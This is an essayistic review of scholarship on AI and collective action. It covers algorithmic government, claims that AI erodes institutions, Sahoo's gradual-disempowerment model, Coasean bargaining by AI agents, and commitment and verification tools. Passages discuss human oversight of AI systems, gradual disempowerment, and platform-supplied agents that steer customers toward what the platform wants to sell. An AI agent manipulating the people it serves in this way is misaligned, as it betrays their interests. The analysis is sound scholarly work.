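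The same goes for ending world hunger. Governments could cancel debts, rewrite trade treaties or redistribute food, and they would have to settle who pays. Rehak accepts that AI can help calculate what might follow from each option, but people still have to choose.

The reasoning is sound, but it shows only that a political choice has to come first, not that people will make that choice together. One official can write an objective without consulting anybody, and the program will run. In another of Rehak's examples, software recommends a city without cars, and people immediately argue about how its designers modelled the city and what priorities they gave it. This case is hopeful because everyone can see that there is something to argue about. If an agency does not disclose its formula, the choice is just as political, but nobody outside the agency knows it has been made.

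### Decisions that people can follow

The philosopher John Danaher gave an early statement of this worry in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). By "algocracy" he meant government that relies on algorithms to make or shape public decisions. He modelled his argument on one by the political philosopher David Estlund against rule by experts. Estlund granted that some people may know better than others what a government should do, but denied that this gives them the right to rule. Danaher argued that public decisions bind people who disagree with them, so those people should be able to take part and to follow the reasons. An algorithm might make better decisions than any official and still fail this test, because its workings are too complex for people to understand.

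Danaher suggested that people could resist by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but they would give up real benefits. Or they could accommodate algorithms, for example by requiring human review or by working in partnership with the machines. He doubted that either approach would succeed without sacrificing other things that people value in public decisions.

Danaher's standard is demanding. Few taxpayers understand the tax code, and most of them pay anyway. But a taxpayer can usually find an accountant or an official who understands it and can explain why she owes what she owes. Danaher's worry is strongest where nobody could give such an explanation.

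Legitimacy also affects whether people cooperate. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) points out that an arrangement coordinates people only as long as they accept it, and that they resist it, work around it or drop out once they see it as illegitimate. A program could have produced a rota as fair as the one at Alanya, but a crew that had no say in it might have been less willing to leave the best site to others.

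### The case that AI destroys institutions

Two Boston University law professors, Hartzog and Silbey (2026), present the most sweeping version of the view in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as law or higher education, which courts and universities put into practice. These norms make people's behaviour predictable enough for strangers to cooperate, and they pass knowledge from one generation to the next. They can also change without losing people's trust. For example, the March of Dimes, an American charity, began as a campaign against polio and turned to birth defects and premature births after the vaccine succeeded. A computer program with the sole objective of reducing polio would have had no basis for making that change.

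Hartzog and Silbey think AI damages institutions in three ways, one of which is the loss of expertise. Staff who pass their work to AI get less practice, and when AI replaces an employee, nobody learns the job from that person and adapts it. If the AI makes mistakes, other people have to find and fix them. The evidence includes a survey in which office workers and other professionals reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. That fits the argument, but self-reported effort cannot show a lasting loss of skill.

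AI also cuts decision-making short. When an insurer's software rejects a medical bill, the patient may learn only that her costs have gone up, not whether there was a good reason. People who cannot see a rule cannot question it or suggest an exception. Automation also removes people who might refuse to go along. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm and did not pass it on. Whistleblowers take comparable risks with their jobs. An AI system has no job to lose, and Hartzog and Silbey think it has no impulse to challenge its superiors.

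The last route is isolation. Someone who takes every question to an agreeable chatbot gets less practice at handling colleagues who disagree. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey about "workslop", AI-made work that leaves the recipient with more to do. Among workers who had received it, 54 per cent saw the sender as less creative than before, and 42 per cent as less trustworthy. This shows that people resent careless work, which is narrower than the claim that AI drives people apart.

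Hartzog and Silbey expect the damage to extend to democracy. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has speculated about an AI president that would talk to everyone and then "optimize for the collective preferences of humanity". This alarms Hartzog and Silbey, who object that companies would own such a machine and that the public would have no say in its rules. The empty plot example suggests a further problem, because even an AI president that knew all three residents' preferences perfectly would have to decide which two residents to disappoint.

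Hartzog and Silbey conclude that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions", and they kept that phrase when they revised the article in June 2026. They consider a milder proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, under which public agencies would use AI only where a person remains accountable, staff can check that the system works, and the agency stays legitimate. They reply that people under pressure to save money or finish quickly will weaken such safeguards. They would rather ban some uses, such as facial recognition surveillance. Whether safeguards fail as reliably as Hartzog and Silbey expect is an empirical question, and the article does not count the cases in which safeguards held.

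Part of their case also depends on AI's errors, which better systems should make rarer. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, avoids this weakness by imagining AI that carries out every task flawlessly once people have specified it. Somebody must still decide which goals to pursue, whose interests count and who answers for the result. Suppose an agency sends an applicant a clear and correct decision, but nobody she can reach can explain why the rule is the way it is. Yao calls this kind of loss "capacity dissolution". It is easy to miss because the agency's letters may be getting faster and better written. Each successful delegation removes another occasion to practise judgement, and people discover the loss only when they need to challenge or repair something.

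Yao's argument is conceptual and does not measure how fast this happens, if it does. It also allows plenty of delegation. Citizens already delegate lawmaking to representatives, and they remain in charge as long as they can understand, criticise and replace those representatives.

### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. In his abstract, which appears in *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, a post about the dispute on the blog Indisputably, he asks what they are comparing AI with. They seem to have in mind courts, universities and newspapers that work as they should, but real ones often do not, as Hartzog and Silbey admit. Perlman wants them to look harder at existing failures and ask when AI might reduce them.

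Perlman's best example is people who cannot afford a lawyer. According to a review of both papers by the law professor Paul Horwitz in Jotwell, an online journal about new legal scholarship, Perlman argues that the fair comparison for them is between imperfect help from AI and no help at all.

This answers the final step of Hartzog and Silbey's argument, which moves from a list of harms to the conclusion that institutions will not survive. It also weakens their point about errors, since a flawed tool can still improve on a worse service. It is a much weaker reply to the claim that institutions will lose their ability to adapt. A court that serves poor people badly today can still reform itself. If its judges gradually stopped giving their own reasons, it could serve more people this year but find reform harder in ten years. Neither side has evidence about a period that long.

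Perlman's own reply illustrates the disagreement. He disclosed that he had thought of nearly all the points himself and that Claude, an AI model, had helped to draft the text. He lost nothing by this if writing only records thoughts, but he may have skipped some of the thinking if, as many teachers believe, people often find out what they think by writing.

Horwitz accepts much of the warning but doubts that AI started the decline of institutions. Trust in American institutions had already been falling for years. He recalls that in 2020 reporters at the *New York Times* revolted against the editor of its opinion pages, over whom they had no authority, and the publisher gave way. In his view, AI speeds up an existing decline in people's commitment to institutions and their rules. If so, keeping AI out would not restore that commitment. Hartzog and Silbey agree that removing AI would not necessarily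 repair anything, but they insist that adding it will make matters worse.

### A loop of disuse

If deliberation weakens when people stop using it, the decline could reinforce itself. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes such a loop in a future where AI matches human abilities. Sahoo expects AI systems that compete for attention to worsen "policy myopia", the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slow, hidden risks. Officials then have to react quickly, so they see human deliberation as a harmful delay and bypass it. Their staff get less practice at judging and contesting the machine's recommendations, so the staff's judgement deteriorates, which gives officials a reason to bypass them more often. People keep their votes and formal powers, but the decisions are made elsewhere. Sahoo regards this as the main way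 that the gradual loss of power feared by Kulveit and colleagues would happen in government.

The model behind the argument is short. Let *C* be an institution's capacity to contest AI recommendations and *D* the share of decisions that it delegates to AI. Each year,

*C* next year = *C* this year × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09),

where the 0.09 applies only if the capacity goes unused. An agency that delegates half its decisions and leaves its capacity unused loses 4 + 9 = 13 per cent a year, which halves its capacity in about five years. As *C* falls, *D* rises, and the decline speeds up. With these rates, Sahoo finds that institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Slower rates put it at 40 to 50 years and faster ones at 8 to 12.

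Nothing in Sahoo's equation allows capacity to grow. In this model, an agency that stopped delegating altogether and retrained all its staff would stop losing capacity but would not regain any. Sahoo is reassured that every set of rates leads to the same end. But trying different rates cannot test whether the decline is irreversible, because Sahoo built that assumption into the equation.

Some links in the loop have much more evidence behind them than others. Deliberation plausibly looks like a cost, since governments have already automated benefits decisions to save money, sometimes with terrible results. There is also some evidence that individuals lose skills they do not use. Trivedi and colleagues, for instance, cite research on pilots whose flying deteriorated because they relied on autopilot.

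The inference from individuals to whole institutions is much weaker. Sahoo's figure of 9 per cent a year rests partly on a study of verbal short-term memory, the ability to hold words in mind for seconds. That study, whose title begins "No temporal decay", provides no evidence of how quickly a ministry loses its ability to plan.

Sahoo argues that crises crowd out prevention, citing a fall in American federal spending on prevention from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. Sahoo also gives the 2007 figure as about 86 per cent of all federal spending, but the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion that year, so the true share would be nearer 6 per cent. The data are not reliable enough to support the conclusion. Even correct figures would show only that politicians neglect prevention, which they also did without advanced AI.

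The remaining links are conjecture. Nobody has shown that institutions with weaker judgement delegate more. After an embarrassing failure, they might delegate less and rehire the people they let go. Nobody has found the point of no return either. But some of Sahoo's remedies make sense even without the full loop. If skills do fade with disuse, a government has good reason to require people to deliberate on its most important decisions, even where a machine would be faster, much as an airline might have its pilots land by hand occasionally.

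### Democracy without the seminar

Some political scientists object that this picture idealises deliberation. People usually come to politics as members of unions, churches and parties, with interests to defend, and they learned much of what they want from those groups. They seldom weigh one another's reasons with open minds. Elections work largely because the losers expect another chance to win, just as players in the repeated public-goods game put up with a bad round when they expect more rounds. A single discussion, however well run, cannot give people that expectation.

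ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes mosques, churches, childcare centres and rural groups, shows what organised politics can do. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while its Muslim groups and some of its rural members supported the ruling. The leaders had spent years meeting regularly to negotiate their differences, and they held the coalition together without anyone having to give up their interests. In 2023 it helped to pass a large package of social laws, although its allies had only a one-seat majority in the state senate. Strong organisations can also do great harm, as when clubs and associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis to rise.

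If these political scientists are right, optimisation may threaten the ties between voters rather than calm debate. A campaign can use AI to send every voter a tailored message, which is cheaper than building a local branch and may win more votes at the next election. But these voters have no ties to one another, and the first issue they disagree on could split them. This too is mostly conjecture. Hartzog and Silbey would probably welcome the argument, since they also value conflict and the slow work of building coalitions.

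A formula can even give people a reason to organise. *Voices in the Code* (2022), by David Robinson, follows the long dispute over an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. The weight it gave to a patient's age or medical history could decide who lived. Doctors and scientists dominated the discussion at first, but patients and donors' families fought for and won a say. After about ten years they reached a compromise that most of those involved could accept. They had negotiated the objective first, as Rehak says people must, and having to write it down gave them something specific to argue about. But kidney patients had an unusually strong motive to persist, and they knew the formula existed, whereas someone whose benefits stop because of a score may not even know there is a formula to contest.

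## The view that AI agents make agreements cheaper

The people who fought over the kidney formula needed about ten years to reach a compromise. Few disputes are worth that much effort, so people usually put up with the problem or leave it to a regulator. Some more hopeful writers think that AI agents could do the bargaining for almost nothing. Neighbours, drivers and factory owners could then settle many of their conflicts themselves, and the large, scattered groups that Olson expected to stay passive could organise.

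### The Coase theorem

Suppose a bakery saves $3,000 a year by heating its oven with wood instead of gas, and the smoke does $5,000 of damage a year to the laundry next door. If the law gives the laundry a right to clean air, the bakery would have to pay at least $5,000 for permission to burn wood. That is more than it saves, so it uses gas. If the law lets the bakery burn wood, the laundry can offer it $4,000 a year to switch, which leaves each of them $1,000 better off. The oven runs on gas either way, and the law affects only who bears the cost. If the smoke did $2,000 of damage, the bakery would burn wood under both laws.

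The economist Ronald Coase argued along these lines in 1960. Medema (2020) notes that George Stigler named the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook, and that economists still dispute its relevance to real problems. *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) lists five conditions for the theorem: property rights are perfect, courts can enforce every contract, bargaining costs nothing, everyone knows what everyone else wants, and everyone is rational. Under these conditions, the parties reach an efficient outcome, in which nobody could gain without someone else losing, and the starting rights affect only how they share the gains.

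A bakery and a laundry can bargain cheaply. Suppose the smoke harms 500 households by $10 a year each, and the law lets the bakery burn what it likes. Switching to gas would still produce a net gain of $2,000 a year, but somebody has to find the households, ask what clean air is worth to them, collect the money and check that the bakery keeps its word. If this costs $5 a household, the total is $2,500 and the deal is not worth making. If software can do it for 5 cents a household, the total is only $25. Most of the optimism about AI agents rests on expected savings of this kind.

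### An agent for every resident

Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, makes an ambitious case for using AI to cut these costs. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent that learns what its owner wants from her choices and their conversations. It might learn that she tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not Sundays, or that she would share a car to work if it added less than ten minutes to the trip. It would pass these terms to millions of other agents when relevant, ideally without revealing anything else about her.

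In one of Krier's examples, a delivery company is planning a truck's route. A parent whose child has asthma wants diesel trucks to stay away, so her agent sets a price for entering the street, and so do her neighbours' agents. The truck's agent compares the total with the cost of a detour. If sixty households each ask for 5 cents and the detour costs $4, the truck pays $3 and drives through. If they each ask for 10 cents, the total is $6 and the truck takes the detour. When a woman on the street goes into labour, the agents let her car through for free, because the neighbours want her to reach the hospital quickly. Krier used to live in a part of London that closed its roads to cars at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and shopkeepers. He would let taxis pay a fee to drive through.

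Large groups could bargain in the same way. If a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could instantly agree on a joint price and present it as one demand. Krier compares the agents to a union that offsets the power of concentrated wealth.

This approach is attractive because it uses information no government has. Ostrom found that officials often know too little to set good limits or to catch the right people, and a ban on trucks applies equally whether they cause a mild nuisance or a child's asthma attack. But a price only reflects what people already want. The agents would not have the sort of conversation in which Chloe might give up the road in exchange for a rerouted bus, unless someone designed them to look for such alternatives.

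### People who hold out

When a project needs someone's consent, she can demand far more than the project costs her. Krier considers a developer who needs every nearby homeowner's consent to put up an ugly building. He suggests that the owners pool their agents. Each owner privately enters the least she would accept, and the software turns the answers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Every owner receives the same price if the deal goes through. Krier argues that an owner who exaggerates therefore risks preventing the deal without increasing her own payment.

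Owners can still gain by overstating the lowest price they would accept. Suppose the software sets a common price for three owners who would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000. That price has to be at least $30,000, so the third owner can raise everybody's payment by entering $33,000, provided that the building is worth at least $99,000 to the developer. The software could remove this incentive by making the developer name a price before the owners answer. But a developer who expects to gain $75,000 could then offer at most $25,000 each. The third owner would refuse, and the building would not go up, even though it is worth $15,000 more than the $60,000 the owners would accept in total. Better software may not solve this problem. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) notes that economists proved in 1983 that such losses can be unavoidable when people do not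 know what a deal is worth to one another.

Krier also proposes a tax on self-declared prices. If an owner claimed that her $400,000 house was worth $10 million in order to block the building, she would owe $100,000 a year at a 1 per cent rate, instead of $4,000. Owners who vetoed a project would also have to compensate the people harmed by the veto, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents. Their agents would work out the sum.

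These measures would discourage bluffing, but the tax would also fall on an owner who sincerely could not bear her street changing. They are also compulsory. An owner with a simple right to refuse owes nobody anything for using it, so Krier's remedies remove part of the right that the bargaining started from. A legislature could reasonably decide to do that, but it would be making a political decision before the agents began bargaining.

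Krier accepts that the state keeps several such tasks. Legislatures and courts decide who starts with which rights. If a truck's agent agrees to pay a fee and the trucking company then refuses, a court has to make the company pay. The state must also deal with dangers that nobody should be able to buy permission to create. For example, the police have to stop a terrorist who plans to release a deadly virus, because he is not looking for a deal.

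In Krier's scheme, some questions would go to a vote in which everyone counts equally, regardless of wealth. He gives the character of a neighbourhood as an example, yet he treats the dispute over the ugly building, which is also about a neighbourhood's character, as a matter of price. Someone would have to decide which disputes go to a vote and which to the market, and the losers would have good reason to contest that decision.

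### Search, haggling and congestion

In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) examine how agents would affect ordinary markets. They expect the clearest gains in searching for a product or a partner. An agent looking for a flat can read every listing instead of the few dozen a person would read. Many people also choose phone contracts that do not match their usage, and phone companies profit from this. An agent with data on its owner's usage would choose better and might end those profits.

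Some jobs will be much easier for agents than others. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, so she can tell an agent what to do in a sentence. A buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the light and many other things, some of which she discovers only by viewing houses. The disputes Krier wants agents to settle, over noise, air and the look of a street, are often more like the buyer's problem than the seller's.

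Haggling would also change, because an agent does not get tired and costs little to run. Shahidi and colleagues imagine agents that begin negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday house in the summer of 2027, and talk to many owners at once. This persistence could produce better deals, but it could also prevent a deal altogether. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that people often gain by sending a negotiator who is less keen on a deal than they are, and that they could instruct an AI agent to hold out as firmly as they like. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for a bicycle that its owner would sell for $60. The buyer's agent is told not to go above $70, and the seller's is told not to go below $90. Each instruction makes sense on its own, but together they prevent a sale that would have benefited both people.

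Easier communication can also create collective action problems. Shahidi and colleagues cite research in which algorithmic writing help made job applicants more likely to be hired. Every applicant therefore has a reason to use such help and to apply more widely. Employers then receive many more tailored letters, which take longer to read and reveal less about who wants the job. One remedy is to deliberately restore the transaction cost that technology removed, by charging people for each application or post. The internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI agents that visit them.

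Sellers may restore some of the friction that agents remove, to serve their own interests. Large price differences persisted online, although many economists had expected the internet to make prices converge because anyone could compare them. Shahidi and colleagues warn that firms may respond to capable agents by disguising their prices more elaborately. A platform may also offer customers its own agent, which will work smoothly but may steer them towards whatever the platform wants to sell. Krier expects customers to quickly abandon agents that don't serve their interests. He may be right where switching is easy, but a platform can make switching hard by blocking outside agents. Shahidi and colleagues leave open the overall effect on people's welfare.

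### Choosing whether to take part

Even if all these difficulties disappeared, so that bargaining was free, agents were loyal and courts enforced every deal, people might still fail to get what they all want. Dixit and Olson (1997) argue in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* that this can happen because a voluntary bargain has two stages. People first decide separately whether to take part, and then only the participants bargain with one another. Someone who expects the others to reach a deal without her may prefer not to take part.

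Ten households live on a dark street. A lamp would cost $10 a month and be worth $3 a month to each of them. If all ten join a group to buy it, each pays $1 and gains $2. But four households are enough, since the lamp is worth $12 a month to them together. Each of the four would pay $2.50 and gain 50 cents, while the other six would pay nothing and gain the full $3. Three households would not buy the lamp, because it is worth only $9 a month to them together.

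Now consider one household that does not know what the other nine will do. If two or fewer join, the lamp does not go up whatever she decides. If exactly three join, she makes the difference, and joining gives her 50 cents instead of nothing. If four or more join, she gets the light anyway, and joining would only cost her a share of the bill, from $2 with four others down to $1 with all nine. When every household joins with the same probability *p*, the households are in equilibrium if joining and staying out are equally attractive:

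0.5 × *P*(3) = 2 × *P*(4) + 1.67 × *P*(5) + 1.43 × *P*(6) + 1.25 × *P*(7) + 1.11 × *P*(8) + 1 × *P*(9),

where *P*(3) is the chance that exactly three of the other nine join, and so on. The left side is what she can expect to gain by joining and the right side is what she can expect to lose. They balance when *p* is about 0.128. On average only 1.3 households join, and four or more do so just 3 per cent of the time. Each household can expect to gain about 6 cents a month, although $2 was available to all of them.

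Better equilibria exist. If everyone somehow knows which four households will join, those four have a reason to do so, because the lamp would not go up without all of them, and the others have a reason to stay out. Dixit and Olson accordingly found outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but they also found that very small transaction costs can destroy the efficient one. If the lamp were worth $2.60 to each household, the four buyers would gain only 10 cents each, which is less than the value of the time they would lose to an evening meeting.

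AI agents would make the meeting almost free, and they could also choose the four households. Krier suggests that agents could act on shared signals, and a lottery is a simple example. Every household would have a 40 per cent chance of gaining 50 cents and a 60 per cent chance of gaining $3, which averages $2. The four households drawn would gain nothing by refusing, provided that refusal meant no lamp. If the agents would instead draw another name, a household could refuse and hope to enjoy the light for free.

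The outcome then depends on whether the group can stick to a threat that would hurt its own members. The ten agents might declare that nobody gets a lamp unless all ten households pay. But if one stays out, the other nine can still buy it for $1.11 each and gain $1.89, so they have good reason to go ahead. A loyal agent would therefore advise its owner to stay out. Krier's coalition of 10,000 residents forms in a nanosecond because he assumes that every resident's agent would choose to join. That is plausible if the factory needs their permission and pays only those who sign. If the residents have to pay the factory to stop, most of them would do better to let others pay. The starting rights may therefore decide whether a large group can reach a deal, although they are supposed to affect only who gets what.

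*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* reports a laboratory experiment in which people played this two-stage game. Outcomes fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson predicted, particularly in larger groups. Talking beforehand made little difference, unlike in Ostrom's experiments with shared resources. Whether AI agents would be as willing to join as people were depends on how their makers train them and what their owners tell them.

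Defenders of Coase can object that a street lamp is a special case, since nobody can keep a neighbour from using the light. In their 2011 paper, Ellingsen and Paltseva replied with an example of a good whose owners can exclude others. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together, each gains 8. But if one family refuses to contribute, the other buys the poor cable and later sells it access for 10. The buyer then gains 5 and the family that waited gains 10. The example assumes that a family that stays out at first cannot make its own offer, which Ellingsen and Paltseva conceded was debatable.

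*Confining the Coase Theorem*, the paper Ellingsen and Paltseva published in 2016, has a narrower and more secure result. It proves that with only two parties, every consistent equilibrium in their model is efficient, whether or not the parties have to take part in the negotiations. With three or more parties who are free to stay away, every such equilibrium is inefficient in some situations, typically because people provide too little of a public good. A bakery and a laundry can therefore bargain to an efficient outcome, as Coase thought, but a city's residents may be unable to, however little bargaining costs.

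Dixit and Olson thought a certain kind of coercion would restore efficiency. Ellingsen and Paltseva suggest that people should sometimes not own all their actions individually, so that nobody can profit by staying outside an agreement. The Alanya fishers had a similar arrangement. A crew owned its boat but had no right to fish wherever it liked, and skipping the meeting did not exempt it from the rota.

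### Rulers who cannot bind themselves

The state enforces private bargains, but no higher authority enforces the state's own promises. Suppose a ruler promises merchants that if they build a harbour, he will take only a fifth of the profits. Both sides would gain, but once the harbour is finished he can take everything, and merchants who foresee this will not build it. According to the "political Coase theorem", people will agree on efficient policies however power is distributed among them, as long as bargaining is free. Krier, following the economist Daron Acemoglu, accepts that the theorem fails when the powerful cannot commit to keeping their promises.

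He replies that if agents record prices and deals publicly, everyone can see what a ruler has stolen, so the ruler loses more support by stealing. He also argues that governments should use AI to watch themselves, with automatic audits of public spending and software that looks for signs of corruption. Both measures would help in a country where voters can remove a government and judges can overrule it. Elsewhere, people might learn how much the ruler took and be unable to do anything about it. A ruler who controls the auditing software can also turn it off.

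The available evidence supports this view's account of the problem more than its proposed solution. *The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory study, found that groups reached better outcomes when players had more ways to commit themselves. This held even when only some players could do so, and even when they had to redistribute political power to make a commitment. The experimenters gave players these options, but a real ruler would have to agree to such limits and may prefer to avoid them.

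AI agents might give ordinary citizens more say in policy by lowering the costs of bargaining. Holcombe, who applies Coase's ideas to politics, argues that a small elite makes policy because its members can bargain with one another at low cost, while high costs exclude everyone else. But the elite may not want others to join. *Coasean Keep-away* argues that parties sometimes create transaction costs on purpose, because they prefer the deal they would get if certain others were absent. Its examples include environmental lawsuits and treaty negotiations. An elite that lost the protection of high costs could create new ones, for example by barring agents from official consultations.

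### What poorer people can bid

Bargaining measures what people will pay or accept, which depends on what they already have. Suppose trucks can take either of two streets, and the fumes do the same harm on both. The families on one street need money and ask for $1 a truck, while the families on the other are comfortable and ask for $10. Every truck will take the cheaper street. The families there have agreed to the payment and prefer it to nothing, but their children breathe all the fumes because their parents are poorer.

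Krier recognises that a poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash at once, so who holds the rights at the start affects what people agree to, as well as how they divide the gains. He would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and revise them through democratic politics. Governments could also give people vouchers for a good AI agent, much as they pay for public defenders, or a basic allowance of computing power to use as they like.

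A voucher would give the poorer street an equally good agent, but that agent might still report, correctly, that its families would take $1. A larger change would require redistributing money or rights, or settling the matter by equal votes. Krier allows for all of these, but they depend on ordinary politics, which he describes as slow, captured and dysfunctional. He hopes agents would improve politics too, by representing citizens continuously instead of once every few years. The poor would still depend on political institutions to protect them from the market for clean air and, on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, would be worse off if automation took their wages.

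### Tools for keeping promises

Many of these failures occur because the parties cannot commit to doing something they will later want to avoid. The ten households would have to carry out a threat against their own wishes, and the ruler would have to keep a promise he would rather break. Some proposals from 2025 and 2026 aim to provide a way to make such commitments.

A program, unlike a person, can let others read its instructions. Hadfield and Koh describe work by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed in 2004 that such programs can cooperate even in a game they play only once. On the dark street, each household could hand its decision to a program that pays $1 if all ten households use the same program and otherwise pays nothing. A household that refuses now loses the lamp, because the other nine programs then pay nothing. Each household gains $2 by taking part.

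The same power to commit can also prevent the households from cooperating. A household that moves first could announce a program that never pays, and the other nine would then do better to buy the lamp without its contribution. So the households might race to be the first to refuse. In practice, an AI agent's commitment is also harder to check than ten lines of code, because today's agents run on neural networks, whose goals and behaviour are hard to interpret even for their makers.

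*Forethought's Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes more practical tools. Forethought, a research organisation, uses "defense-favoured" for tools designed to be more useful for protecting people than for harming them. The proposals include AI mediators that search for a compromise after hearing each side in private, and AI arbitrators that settle disputes cheaply. Confidential monitoring matters most to rivals. Suppose two companies agree to limit a risky activity, but neither will open its files to the other. An AI inspector could read both sets of files and report only whether each company had kept its word. A fast inspector would also make cheating easier to deter, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly gain more from cheating when others are slow to notice it.

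Forethought acknowledges that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations does not yet exist, and that no arbitrator can yet prove its neutrality. A mediator also cannot always expect honesty, since in some negotiations a party will gain by lying to it.

ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding work on such problems through Scaling Trust, a programme worth nearly £50 million. Obadia (2026), who wrote the case for the programme, argues that AI is already causing the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements to collapse. The programme's main planned project is an arena where agents will run organisations in a small economy, trade with one another and sell real products, so that teams can test whether the agents coordinate securely. In an earlier ARIA project, described in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Samuele Marro and colleagues studied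 whether agents that do not trust each other can write contracts and keep to them.

Conspirators also need to trust each other. Members of a cartel cannot sue a partner who secretly cuts his prices, and a general who joins a coup has to fear that another plotter will inform on him. These difficulties protect everyone else, but an inspector that can confirm a promise without revealing it to outsiders would be as useful to plotters as to honest companies. Forethought lists dangers including price-fixing, crime rings, coups and AI companies colluding against the public. It still expects some versions of the technology to do more good than harm, partly because the rest of society could use them to organise against such groups, but it is not yet confident which versions.

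Olson's argument suggests one way to distinguish tools that help large groups organise from tools that help a few executives collude. Large groups mostly fail to organise because they have too many members to find, consult and collect money from. Tools that make this easier help them more than they help five executives who can already meet in person. The executives mainly lack trust in one another, so secret verification would help them most. A tool that worked only in public would be safer, but honest rivals also want secrecy to protect designs or military plans. Forethought finds the same difficulty with software that would introduce people who share an interest. Governments and companies can use the software for surveillance if it reveals what people want, and criminals can use it to find partners if it keeps everything private.

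## The view that institutions adapt and politics decides the outcome

Krier's agents would still need courts to enforce their deals and legislatures to decide who starts with which rights. Other writers expect institutions to do much more. They make two claims. The first is that AI will change society over decades, so institutions can change along with it. The second is that societies mostly fail to act together because some people gain from the failure, and better software does not change that. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a government might have forty years to prepare for AI and fail to do so because its main donors preferred things as they were.

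### From invention to everyday use

The best-known case for the claim about time is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything. They separate invention, which produces better AI methods, from innovation, which turns those methods into products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work to use them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first.

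The adoption of electricity shows why the last stage is slow. At first, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric power, left everything else in place and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after Edison's first power station, when owners rearranged whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They listed about 50 ways institutions use software to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most rely on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that tests miss. The company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis that relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of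 cases in hospitals. This failure is a good reason for caution, but hospitals were not cautious enough with the tool.

In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a comment on Hadfield and Koh's paper, the economist Kevin Bryan (2025) applies the same history to AI agents. To a farmer in 1885, he suggests, the obvious benefits of electricity and the petrol engine would have been a lamp in the kitchen and a quicker trip to market. The tractor and the electric water pump mattered far more, but thirty years later many farmers still had not benefited from them. Tractors required new ploughs, wheels that could be adjusted for cotton and corn, larger farms, grain silos and people who could repair engines.

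Agents face similar obstacles. A carmaker's agent might negotiate a 20,000-page contract with a supplier, covering more contingencies than any person could understand. It is unclear whether a manager who has to sign it should be liable for terms she cannot read. Her colleagues may also hide information from the agent if its decisions could damage their careers. If Bryan is right, the cheap agreements that Krier hopes for will arrive long after the software that could negotiate them. Bryan notes that large corporations also needed new laws and kinds of career, and got them, but he leaves open whether institutions will adapt quickly enough this time.

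### Races that regulators have ended

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the pessimists that companies cut corners to beat their rivals, but argue that this can be stopped. American meatpackers, mines, steamboat operators and clothing factories all competed at the expense of safety because other people bore the cost of accidents. They stopped when regulation shifted that cost to them. In Alexander's lake example, a fine of $300 a month for switching off a filter would leave an owner who did so $1 a month worse off.

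The disagreement with Critch is therefore partly testable. Critch expects companies that keep tight control of their software to lose to those that do not, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled software to make too many mistakes to succeed commercially. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo expanded cautiously and has the best safety record, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax. These are only a few companies, and part of the pressure on them came from the threat of losing a licence, so the example supports regulation better than it supports the market. Blame is also easy to assign here, since everyone can see whose car caused a crash. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went differently. It is very hard to trace a harm to a recommendation algorithm, TikTok pushed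 its competitors to rely more on such algorithms, and regulators were slow to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that countries will compete by relaxing their safety rules, because accidents mostly hurt a country's own citizens. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. However, they leave military AI out of their analysis, and arms races are among the traps that even Nintil accepts as real.

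They concede that a person who has to approve every decision will either start approving them without scrutiny or lose out to a less safe system that works without her. They prefer audits, automatic shut-offs, limits on what a system can access, and monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens. They expect a growing share of jobs to consist of this kind of supervision. That would keep people in charge, but it answers Kulveit and colleagues only if supervision requires many people. If one employee can supervise a thousand AI agents, the workers who are no longer needed still lose their bargaining power.

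### Resilience, and who would build it

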